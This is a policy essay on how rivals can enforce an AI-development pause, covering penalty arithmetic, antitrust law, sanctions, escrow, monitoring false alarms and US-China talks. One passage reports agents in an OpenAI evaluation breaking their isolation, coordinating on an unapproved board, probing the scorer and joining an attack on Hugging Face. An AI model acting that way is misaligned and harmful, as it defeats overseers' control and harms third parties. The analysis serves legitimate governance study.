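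A can get better evidence by looking for preparations that are of little use under the agreement. B might buy far more chips than its customers need, connect an empty building to a large power supply, or stockpile the fast networking equipment that would turn separate pods back into one large cluster. A sincere B might do the same because it feared that A would leave first. A could offer to store its spare networking equipment under B's cameras if B stored its own under A's. Each would then have some warning if the other began to take its equipment out, though neither would learn what the other wanted.

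## Making a breach costly or impossible

An inspector's report will deter B from cheating only if B expects to lose something after A reads it, such as money, A's cooperation, or the advantage it cheated to get. A more ambitious approach is to make a breach very hard or impossible, but most ways of doing this need technology that doesn't exist yet.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let r be the chance that A catches a breach, G what B gains from it, and F the penalty B pays if caught. If B keeps its gain either way, cheating stops paying when

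rF ≥ G

The three checks in the previous section had a 79 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run if they were independent, or 55 per cent if they might share a weakness. To deter a breach worth 50 to the cheater, the penalty would have to be about 63 in the first case and 91 in the second.

If B also loses its gain when caught, it profits only when it escapes, and the condition becomes rF ≥ (1 − r)G.

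| Chance of catching B | Penalty needed if B keeps a gain of 50 | Penalty needed if B also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 63 | 13 |
| 55% | 91 | 41 |
| 20% | 250 | 200 |

Confiscating the gain helps most when detection is already good. At a hidden site where A has only a 20 per cent chance of catching B, the penalty needed to deter B is enormous with or without confiscation, and B may be unable to pay it. If B is a company worth 150, raising the fine beyond 150 would not deter it any further.

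The gains from AI research are also hard to confiscate. A court could order B to delete a model it had trained in secret, but B's researchers would still remember which methods worked.

### Ending cooperation after a breach

Rivals with no court to enforce their agreement can still punish a breach by ending the agreement. Suppose A and B each get 3 in each period when both keep their promise, while B gets 4 in each period when it cheats undetected. A discovers the breach after a detection lag of k periods and stops cooperating for good, and both then get 0. Let d be B's discount factor, the value it places today on a payoff of 1 in the next period.

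- Keeping the promise for ever is worth 3 / (1 − d) to B.
- Cheating is worth 4(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d), because the gains stop after k periods.

B should therefore keep its promise if dᵏ ≥ 1/4. If B's payoff from cheating were 10 per period instead of 4, the condition would be dᵏ ≥ 7/10.

| Detection lag in periods | Lowest d at which B keeps its promise, if cheating pays 4 | Lowest d if cheating pays 10 |
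|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If A discovers a breach after one period, even a very impatient B will keep its promise. If discovery takes twelve periods, B will keep it only if it cares almost as much about the next period as about this one. The value of d depends on both B's patience and the chance that there will be a next period. If there is a 15 per cent chance each month that the agreement collapses or somebody wins the race outright, d can't be higher than 0.85, and a lag of twelve months makes cheating worthwhile.

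B gains more from a given lag when AI progress is fast. If models improve twice as quickly, four weeks of secret training gain B as much ground as eight weeks did before, and the discount factor B needs rises from 0.71 to 0.84. A longer lead may also be worth more per week than a short one, which moves B towards the right-hand column. And if B expects its lead to become decisive before A notices, it has no reason to care about losing A's cooperation.

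A threat to end cooperation permanently is also slightly implausible, because B can foresee that once A has caught it, both would do better to start again than to race forever. A threat to suspend cooperation for a fixed time is easier to believe. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original payoffs, a suspension of two periods would deter B if A needed four periods to notice a breach. If A needed twelve, the suspension would have to last eighteen. Slow detection therefore requires the parties to agree on long suspensions that neither may want to carry out.

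### Should sanctions apply to everyone?

Besides ending cooperation, someone could punish unsafe development directly, targeting either every developer that takes risks or only those that had promised not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these approaches in a mathematical model of a race.

In the model, two developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that costs it everything it has won. If the unsafe speed is 1.5, the model has three zones:

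- If the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, the developers do better on average when both are unsafe, since the extra speed makes up for the risk.
- If it is between 33 and 78 per cent, they do better when both are safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize.
- If it is above 78 per cent, safe development spreads without any help.

Unsafe development needs a sanction only in the middle zone. Punishing it everywhere would also slow developers in the first zone, where speed is beneficial in the model. Regulators may not know which zone they are in until it is too late.

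Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. Either the other developer or an outside institution can then slow down a violator, but nobody punishes a developer that openly refused to commit. They found that, with either kind of punisher, this arrangement produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, without suppressing the useful risks in the first zone.

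The result somewhat supports attaching penalties to voluntary promises such as A and B's. But in the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an AI disaster could harm everyone else too, a 30 per cent risk would hardly be acceptable just because the developers came out ahead. The model also assumes that the punisher can see violations from the previous round, and that many developers gradually copy whichever strategy has done best. A handful of companies in a single race might never get the chance to learn this way.

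### Why antitrust law may punish the promise itself

American companies could ask a court to impose the penalty. A and B might sign a contract requiring whoever broke the pause to pay the other a fixed sum. OpenAI's contracts with its evaluators would help little here, because its competitors are not parties to them and would struggle to sue over them.

A court might refuse to enforce a contract directly between A and B on the grounds that it was an illegal agreement between competitors, and A would then get nothing if B broke it. Even if both companies kept their promises, customers who could show that the contract had harmed them could sue both for three times their losses.

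The law firm Holland & Knight explains how a pacing agreement could violate the Sherman Act. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, whatever the reasons for them, including price fixing and "naked" output restrictions, whose only purpose is to limit production. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A pacing agreement could look like an output restriction because the companies would be agreeing to develop better models later. If a court treated it as illegal in itself, Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

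According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow development together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But the second promise is worse for A because it leaves B free to race.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the danger is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that AI companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output. He would defend them under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to agree to restrictions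 that a legitimate joint project needs. The consumers' suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, described earlier, may test these arguments.

An agreement about safety can also end up limiting safety work, so A and B should make sure theirs sets a minimum and never a maximum. Clubic reports that carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and that the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for this.

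### What a waiver or safe harbour would change

Amodei asked for government mediation or waivers because he recognised this problem. Mediation would offer less protection than a waiver if it meant only that officials attended the talks. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. If a statute itself limited training, A and B could obey it without making any agreement with each other.

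Mondaq distinguishes several other kinds of protection that people often confuse. Congress could pass an exemption, which would protect the companies from private plaintiffs as well as the government. Guidance from an agency is easier to get but covers only the agency's own decisions about whom to pursue. Courts may find the guidance persuasive, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. A safe harbour defines the protected conduct in advance, and its strength depends on whether Congress or an agency created it.

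Existing safe harbours offer limited protection. Holland & Knight consider the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research ventures, only a partial safeguard. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the general federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included safety zones. The newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, reported that the public had until May 2026 to comment on a replacement, which the agencies had not yet issued. One submission proposed protecting joint research by companies with up to 25 per cent of a market. Such a threshold might exclude the largest developers, whose restraint matters most.

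Companies have asked for different things. In September Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety discussions with Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver. But those discussions seem to have been about cooperating on safety, not slowing down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

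Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed something much narrower, a bill that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described there, it would help A warn B about a dangerous model but would not protect a promise between them to stop training.

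Opponents of an antitrust exemption first question the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulation would keep out challengers, while the exemption would free the incumbents from competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

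The antitrust officials mentioned earlier think that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption. This should reassure companies that want to share warnings about vulnerabilities. It is less reassuring for A and B, because a court would have to decide whether a mutual pause counts as legitimate cooperation.

Ferguson's objection is strongest against an exemption that lets companies choose their own limits in private. Congress could answer much of this objection by requiring companies to publish the terms, keeping prices and customers out of the agreement, and ending the protection after a fixed time unless it is renewed. Publication would also help a rival, which can hold B to published terms more easily than to a private understanding.

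### Regulators and courts as enforcers

Regulators can already punish companies for some false statements about safety, whether or not a rival relied on them. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. In October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other companies.

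The FTC asked for promotional materials as well as records of security failures, so it could compare what the companies told the public with what they did. An evaluator tries to make much the same comparison, but a company can refuse an evaluator's request far more easily than a federal subpoena.

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations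 yet, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Still, the state's demand for profits and the power to order changes are probably much better deterrents than the fines.

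California also has a lot to lose from a harsh judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which should make the threat of enforcement more credible to other companies.

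State legislatures can attach penalties to a company's own promises. Under California's frontier AI law of 2025, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer violates its published safety framework. By the formula above, a 79 per cent chance of paying $1 million would deter only breaches worth less than $790,000. Such a law may still matter because it gives an official a reason to investigate.

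Congress could override newer state rules on outside evaluation and audits, as the draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October would have done. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws weaker than the bill. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December.

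None of these enforcers acts on behalf of a competitor. If B promised A in private to pause and then kept training, the FTC and California would have little reason to act unless B had also misled the public or broken a safety law. B could make the promise riskier to break by publishing it, repeating it in its safety framework and telling investors about it, because each step would give another enforcer grounds to act on a breach.

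### Penalties between states

A state can't rely on a court to punish a rival for breaking a pause, so it has to choose a response it can carry out itself.

The mildest response is reciprocity. If B trains one model above the agreed cap, A allows itself one too, and the rest of the agreement survives. A loses little by doing this, so B should expect it. But matching a breach doesn't take away B's head start.

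If A withdraws, B loses all the benefits of A's restraint but also escapes every limit. The threat of withdrawal is therefore a poor deterrent against a state that was already preparing to leave. Governments may also be slow to withdraw. The United States took five years to leave the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it.

Economic sanctions can be more severe, but a powerful state may be able to block them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Patell and Guest offer as a precedent for automatic penalties, was designed to prevent this. If any participant complained of significant non-performance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its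 validity. An AI agreement could copy the voting rule, but the United States and China would be much harder to sanction than Iran, and other countries would lose more by trying.

A sanction also deters only if B can avoid it by complying. Lau and colleagues report that Congress was considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban may be justified on security grounds, but if Washington withholds the chips whatever Beijing does, it can't threaten to withhold them after a breach.

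*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage instead. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, a rival would disable its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. The prospect of sabotage should deter each state from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

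As a deterrent, sabotage requires no trust between the parties and takes away the gain from a breach. In the earlier table, removing the gain cut the necessary penalty from 63 to 13 when detection was good. But A has to find the project first. If the site is hidden and A has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it, sabotage alone would leave B with an 80 per cent chance of success.

Researchers also disagree about whether states would attack. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think preventive conflict is very likely, at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other. If Burdette and colleagues are right, B may not take the threat seriously. Patell and Guest also criticise a later article by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja for claiming that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, without considering whether states could build that trust.

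The threat of sabotage could also make verification harder. An honest B that feared an attack would have good reason to bury its data centres, scatter them and keep their locations secret. A would then be less able to confirm that B was honest, and its threats against a dishonest B would be weaker too.

A state could also make it harder for its own leaders to break a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state, so that a president who ignored it would face political consequences. The requirement would need careful drafting, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Such a strike could fall outside the definition in a 2014 bill, which described a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected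 to last, more than a week. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president withhold information from most members for a long time.

### Putting something valuable in a third party's hands

Escrow sets aside the penalty before any breach occurs. Patell and Guest propose that the United States give valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it uses powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This avoids relying on American voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise.

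The size of the deposit has to satisfy the same formula as any other penalty. If exploiting its advantage were worth 50 to the United States, and the third party had a 79 per cent chance of detecting this and keeping the deposit, the deposit would have to be worth at least about 63. To keep it from becoming trivial as AI makes the country richer, Patell and Guest suggest increasing it over time, or using assets that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

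It is also unclear when the United States should get its assets back. If the agreement set a date, an aggressive government could wait until the day after to break its promise. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to house many American AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as the promise held, so nobody would need to return them. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

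States could do this with existing technology, but they would need to trust the host a good deal. An honest United States would worry that the host might seize the chips anyway or copy the models running on them. An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

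A and B could use a simpler version for a six-month pause. Each company would deposit money with a bank, and the company's refund would depend on the assessor's weekly verdict. This needs no new technology either, and a return date is much easier to set for such a short period. The companies would still have to establish whether the underlying agreement was legal.

### Making the breach impossible

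A foreclosure guarantee takes away the option of breaking a promise. Patell and Guest consider two versions for AI systems. The United States could build systems that lack the capabilities needed to overpower another country, or systems that have those capabilities but refuse to use them for this purpose, even when the government asks.

The second version is beyond current methods, because developers can't make AI systems reliably refuse. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply. A rival would therefore need proof that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection and that no secret model existed.

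Removing dangerous capabilities is no easier. A system that is good at scientific research may help invent a weapon even if it has no specific training in weapons. Developers might have to block a lot of useful science to rule this out. Hardware that limits what a model can do might take several years to develop and would not solve this problem.

Even a perfect guarantee about one system might not last, because that system could help build a successor without the guarantee. To prevent this, each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that would not refuse in the same way. Patell and Guest warn that such a mechanism could make it impossible to correct a system's goals later, and that somebody could use it to lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

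Two other proposals apply to weapons and infrastructure:

- An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987.
- Automatic degradation disables important assets if their owner strikes first, for example by cutting the power to military data centres.

An active shield has to detect correctly whether an attack is under way, even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and an enemy might conceal one to keep it locked. A rival would also want most of the owner's arsenal to be locked in this way, because ordinary weapons could still start a war. A geographical limit would be easier to build and check, because a missile that shuts down when it enters a certain country's airspace only has to detect its own location.

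Automatic degradation could be disastrous if it went off by mistake. An enemy might disable American defences by faking evidence of an American first strike. The parties could let someone cancel the penalty, as the Security Council could in Iran's case, but a state with overwhelming power might then force the cancellation. Locking the assets for a limited time would make a mistake less harmful but also weaken the deterrent.

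| Mechanism | Could states use it now? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money or other assets in escrow | Yes | A large enough deposit and a safe return date |
| Chips in another country | Yes | A host that both sides trust and the owner can't overpower |
| Instructions to respect other countries' sovereignty, built into AI systems | Only as a weak signal | Reliable obedience, and proof that nobody has changed the model |
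| Hardware limits on AI capabilities | No | Several years of development, and a way to separate dangerous research from useful research |
| Active shields | Perhaps for simple geographical limits | Sensors that neither side can deceive, and inspection of the whole arsenal |
| Automatic degradation | Not safely | Reliable detection of a first strike |

Patell and Guest describe escrow, active shields and automatic degradation as speculative and far outside normal security policy. They think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to them today, and are not sure it should. But a mechanism could be useful without a full guarantee. If an active shield made a first strike likely to fail, a rival would have less reason to launch one, even if it still distrusted the government that owned the shield.

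## Responding to ambiguous evidence when each side suspects the other

Penalties depend on accurate findings, but much of the evidence A collects will be consistent with both a violation and an innocent explanation. Power use at one of B's data centres might jump because B has begun a secret training run or because it has signed a large new customer. A has to respond before it knows which explanation is true, and B will judge A's intentions by that response.

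### What a warning is worth

Suppose a monitor reviews B's records every quarter. It flags 90 per cent of the quarters in which B violates the agreement and 5 per cent of those in which B complies. If B commits violations in 10 per cent of quarters, then out of 1,000 quarters the monitor will flag 90 of the 100 with violations and 45 of the 900 without. A flagged quarter therefore has a 67 per cent chance of including a violation (90 out of 135).

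If B violates the agreement in only 2 per cent of quarters, the monitor will flag 18 violations and 49 compliant quarters, so a flagged quarter has a 27 per cent chance of being a violation. The monitor is as accurate as before, but most of its flags are now wrong because violations are so rare.

A doesn't know how often B cheats, which is why it wanted a monitor. Two officials in A can therefore reason correctly from the same flag and still disagree. An official who initially put the chance of cheating at 10 per cent will conclude that B probably cheated, while a colleague who put it at 2 per cent will conclude that it probably didn't.

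False alarms also accumulate. If B complies for eight quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. If the same monitor also watches A, and A complies too, the chance rises to 56 per cent, so an agreement that ended automatically at the first flag would probably collapse within two years even if neither side cheated.

An automatic fine is gentler, but honest parties will sometimes have to pay it too. Cheating raises B's chance of a fine in any quarter from 5 to 90 per cent, so the fine must be about 59 to deter a breach worth 50 to B. An honest B would then expect to pay about 24 in fines over eight quarters, and might reasonably refuse to sign.

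Suppose instead that B pays only if a second check confirms the flag, and that this check confirms 80 per cent of real violations and 10 per cent of false alarms. B is then fined 72 per cent of the time when it violates the agreement and 0.5 per cent of the time when it complies. The fine has to rise to about 70, but an honest B expects to pay less than 3 over the eight quarters. The drawback is that a dishonest B could keep training during the check. The automatic response to a flag should therefore do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as starting the check and freezing the disputed activity, and the fine should be imposed only after confirmation.

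A could also wait for a second flag. If a violation would last for both quarters and the monitor's errors were independent, two flags in a row would raise the probability of a violation from 27 per cent to 87 per cent. But if a new customer caused the first flag, that customer will probably still be there next quarter and could cause another false alarm. A will therefore usually learn more from a different kind of evidence than from a second reading of the same monitor.

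### Concessions that look like tricks

All of this assumes that A weighs the evidence fairly. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments often don't, because people tend to fit new information into what they already believe.

In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, then the American secretary of state, attributed the cut to economic need and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. In a study that Jervis drew on, the political scientist Ole Holsti found that Dulles's general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly improved when its behaviour became less hostile, because he attributed the change to weakness.

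In terms of the earlier arithmetic on signals, Dulles thought an insincere Soviet Union was at least as likely to cut its army as a sincere one. Someone who thinks this about every concession won't become less suspicious when he sees one, but hostile acts will still confirm his suspicion.

Jervis also argued that observers see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. In early December 1966, during the Vietnam War, American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi while Polish diplomats were trying to arrange talks between the United States and North Vietnam. American officials had approved the raids weeks earlier and bad weather had delayed them, but to North Vietnamese leaders they looked like deliberate pressure. That interpretation was not entirely wrong, because President Johnson let further raids go ahead later that month despite Polish warnings, and the talks never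 took place. AI companies are also large organisations, and the people who make promises may not know what the people scheduling the chips are doing.

Suspicion is sometimes right. American officials correctly doubted the Soviet story about contaminated meat in Sverdlovsk. Jervis accepted this, and he treated British leaders' excessive trust in Hitler in the 1930s as the opposite misperception. He also thought it reasonable to keep a well-supported belief when one report contradicts it, as scientists do when a single experiment conflicts with an established theory. So A can't solve the problem by deciding to be more trusting.

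Before the evidence arrives, A can write down what it would expect to see if B were sincere and what it would expect if B were not. If the two lists are the same, A's monitoring can't help it judge B's intentions. If they differ, A will find it harder to conclude afterwards that whatever B did was a sign of insincerity.

In September, President Trump said of China, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He may be right, but China's wish for American restraint is poor evidence of its motive. A country that is behind gains from a slowdown, and a government that sincerely feared AI would want one too.

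### A breach that nobody intended

With AI, a developer's own system can break the developer's promise, a difficulty Jervis didn't have to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answer keys.

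This attack could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting it. If OpenAI had promised a rival not to break into other companies' systems, the attack would have broken that promise, but the rival would have learned almost nothing from it about what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

Whether B keeps its promise depends on its ability to control its systems as well as on its sincerity. Suppose A is 95 per cent sure that B is sincere, and thinks a sincere B has an 85 per cent chance of keeping its systems under control. The chance that B keeps the promise is then about 81 per cent, just below the trust threshold of 83 per cent in the original game. A might therefore have to refuse the agreement even though it hardly doubts B's motives.

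An insincere B could also leave its controls weak on purpose and then excuse what its agents did as this kind of accident. An agreement can deal with this by making each developer responsible for what its systems do, whether or not anyone intended it. B's intentions would still affect how severe the response was.

Rivals may not be inclined to forgive accidents involving AI systems. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* points out that people tend to see intention where there is none. It also cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft. They seem to want to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. A reputation for punishing such errors might encourage governments to control their systems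 better, but it would also make conflict more likely after an accident.

### What prompt disclosure adds

B can make an accident easier to believe by reporting it before anyone else does. Suppose B's agents have attacked another company, and A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B ordered it. Suppose also that 60 per cent of developers who had an accident would report it within two days of finding out, but only 5 per cent of those who ordered an attack would. A's suspicion should then fall to about 8 per cent if B reports the attack in that time, and rise to about 70 per cent if B doesn't.

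The report is much weaker evidence of innocence if it comes after the victim has gone public. A guilty developer then has little to lose by admitting involvement and claiming it was an accident. If 30 per cent of guilty developers would do so, the same report should reduce A's suspicion only to 33 per cent.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the deadline has to run from the moment the developer finds out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. So OpenAI's silence during the week after the attack was not concealment, though a rival could not have known that at the time. An agreement could require B to record when its staff first saw each warning and to let an evaluator read the record. It would also need to penalise slow detection, because otherwise B could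 avoid its duty to report by not looking.

Outsiders can check a developer's disclosure against someone else's account, as METR's report let them do for part of OpenAI's. A guilty developer would have more to fear from a visit like METR's than from writing its own report.

### From a question to an exit

A and B should agree on how to handle a suspicious reading before either has one, since any procedure that either side proposes afterwards will look like an accusation. The agreed procedure might have five steps.

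1. Query. A privately asks B about a specific reading, with a deadline for the answer.
2. Explanation. B replies with records that the assessor can check.
3. Challenge inspection. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors visit a place that A chooses, at short notice.
4. Proportionate suspension. If the evidence still points to a breach, A relaxes its own restraint by about as much as B appears to have relaxed its restraint.
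5. Exit. A leaves the agreement if the breach is large and confirmed, or if B blocks the procedure.

The second step can resolve many cases with little effort. Suppose a flag has left A 67 per cent confident that B cheated. If an innocent B could produce matching records 90 per cent of the time and a guilty B 20 per cent of the time, matching records should lower A's confidence to 31 per cent, and a failure to produce them should raise it to 94 per cent. A 31 per cent chance of cheating is too high to ignore but too low to justify a penalty, so A might ask for a closer look at that data centre next quarter.

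The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-developed version of the first three steps. A state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state may not refuse, but it can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours.

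Yet no state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and it may reveal how it got its information. A and B could agree that each gets a fixed number of challenges a year and is expected to use them all, so that a visit would no longer be an accusation. The quota would also limit how much A could spy on B under the cover of inspection.

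While the procedure runs, B could shut down the disputed chips under seal. This would stop any secret run on them, so B would gain nothing at that site by delaying. An honest B would lose a few days' use of one building, and A could compensate it for that if the inspectors found nothing.

Suspension needs care because it can set off repeated retaliation. Suppose each party copies the other's last move. A false alarm leads A to train an extra model, B sees a real breach and trains one too, and A responds by training another. Two honest parties could go on like this indefinitely. Researchers have found that in repeated games with errors, rules that sometimes forgive a defection do better than strict matching. An agreement can build in similar forgiveness by stating that a suspension the procedure allows is not itself a breach, and by giving each suspension an end date.

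### Osgood's graduated steps

These procedures assume that an agreement exists. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood asked how two enemies might begin when they trust each other too little to negotiate an agreement. He proposed that one of them take a series of small conciliatory steps, a strategy he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction.

The first side announces each step beforehand, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to do something comparable, without requiring a promise first. The other side must be able to verify each step. The first side continues for a while even if it gets no answer, and takes larger steps as the other reciprocates. It keeps enough strength to defend itself, and if the other side takes advantage, it responds firmly but does no more than it has to.

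The announcements are meant to overcome the suspicion that Jervis described. An observer can explain away a single concession as a trick or a sign of weakness. Several costly steps, all taken on the dates promised, are harder to explain away.

Supporters often cite the events of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed his speech. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had badly frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, so it is hard to know how much the steps contributed.

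How large should the first step be? It should satisfy two limits, which a pause in AI training can illustrate. Suppose A leads B by 12 weeks and needs a lead of at least 9 to respond safely if B cheats. It can then afford to lose 3 weeks in total, however optimistic it is. The second limit depends on the odds. If A would value a matching response from B as highly as 6 weeks of lead, and B has a probability p of responding, a pause of w weeks is worthwhile if

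6p ≥ w(1 − p)

This allows a pause of up to 4 weeks at p = 0.4, so the 3-week safety limit sets the maximum. At p = 0.2, it allows only 1.5 weeks.

A first step can also be too small. In Kydd's model, an insincere rival will match a trivial concession to exploit a larger one later. Osgood suggests increasing the steps gradually, but this only helps if the rival is tempted to cheat before the stakes become dangerous. A should therefore plan the whole series in advance and make sure B could not win the race by cheating at any one step. If A has only 3 weeks to spare, it might start with one and keep two in reserve.

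### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun with steps much smaller than a pause. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks on AI safety. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

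The United States and China did not issue a joint text on their September talks. Each government presented its own version, according to Știrile ProTV's *Ce au convenit Trump și Xi și ce au evitat să discute*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would call for a message or what each side would have to tell the other.

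In a 10 November speech quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in the next round of talks the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) adds that Bessent thought later talks might cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents, which could include incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

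Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Bessent's version did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

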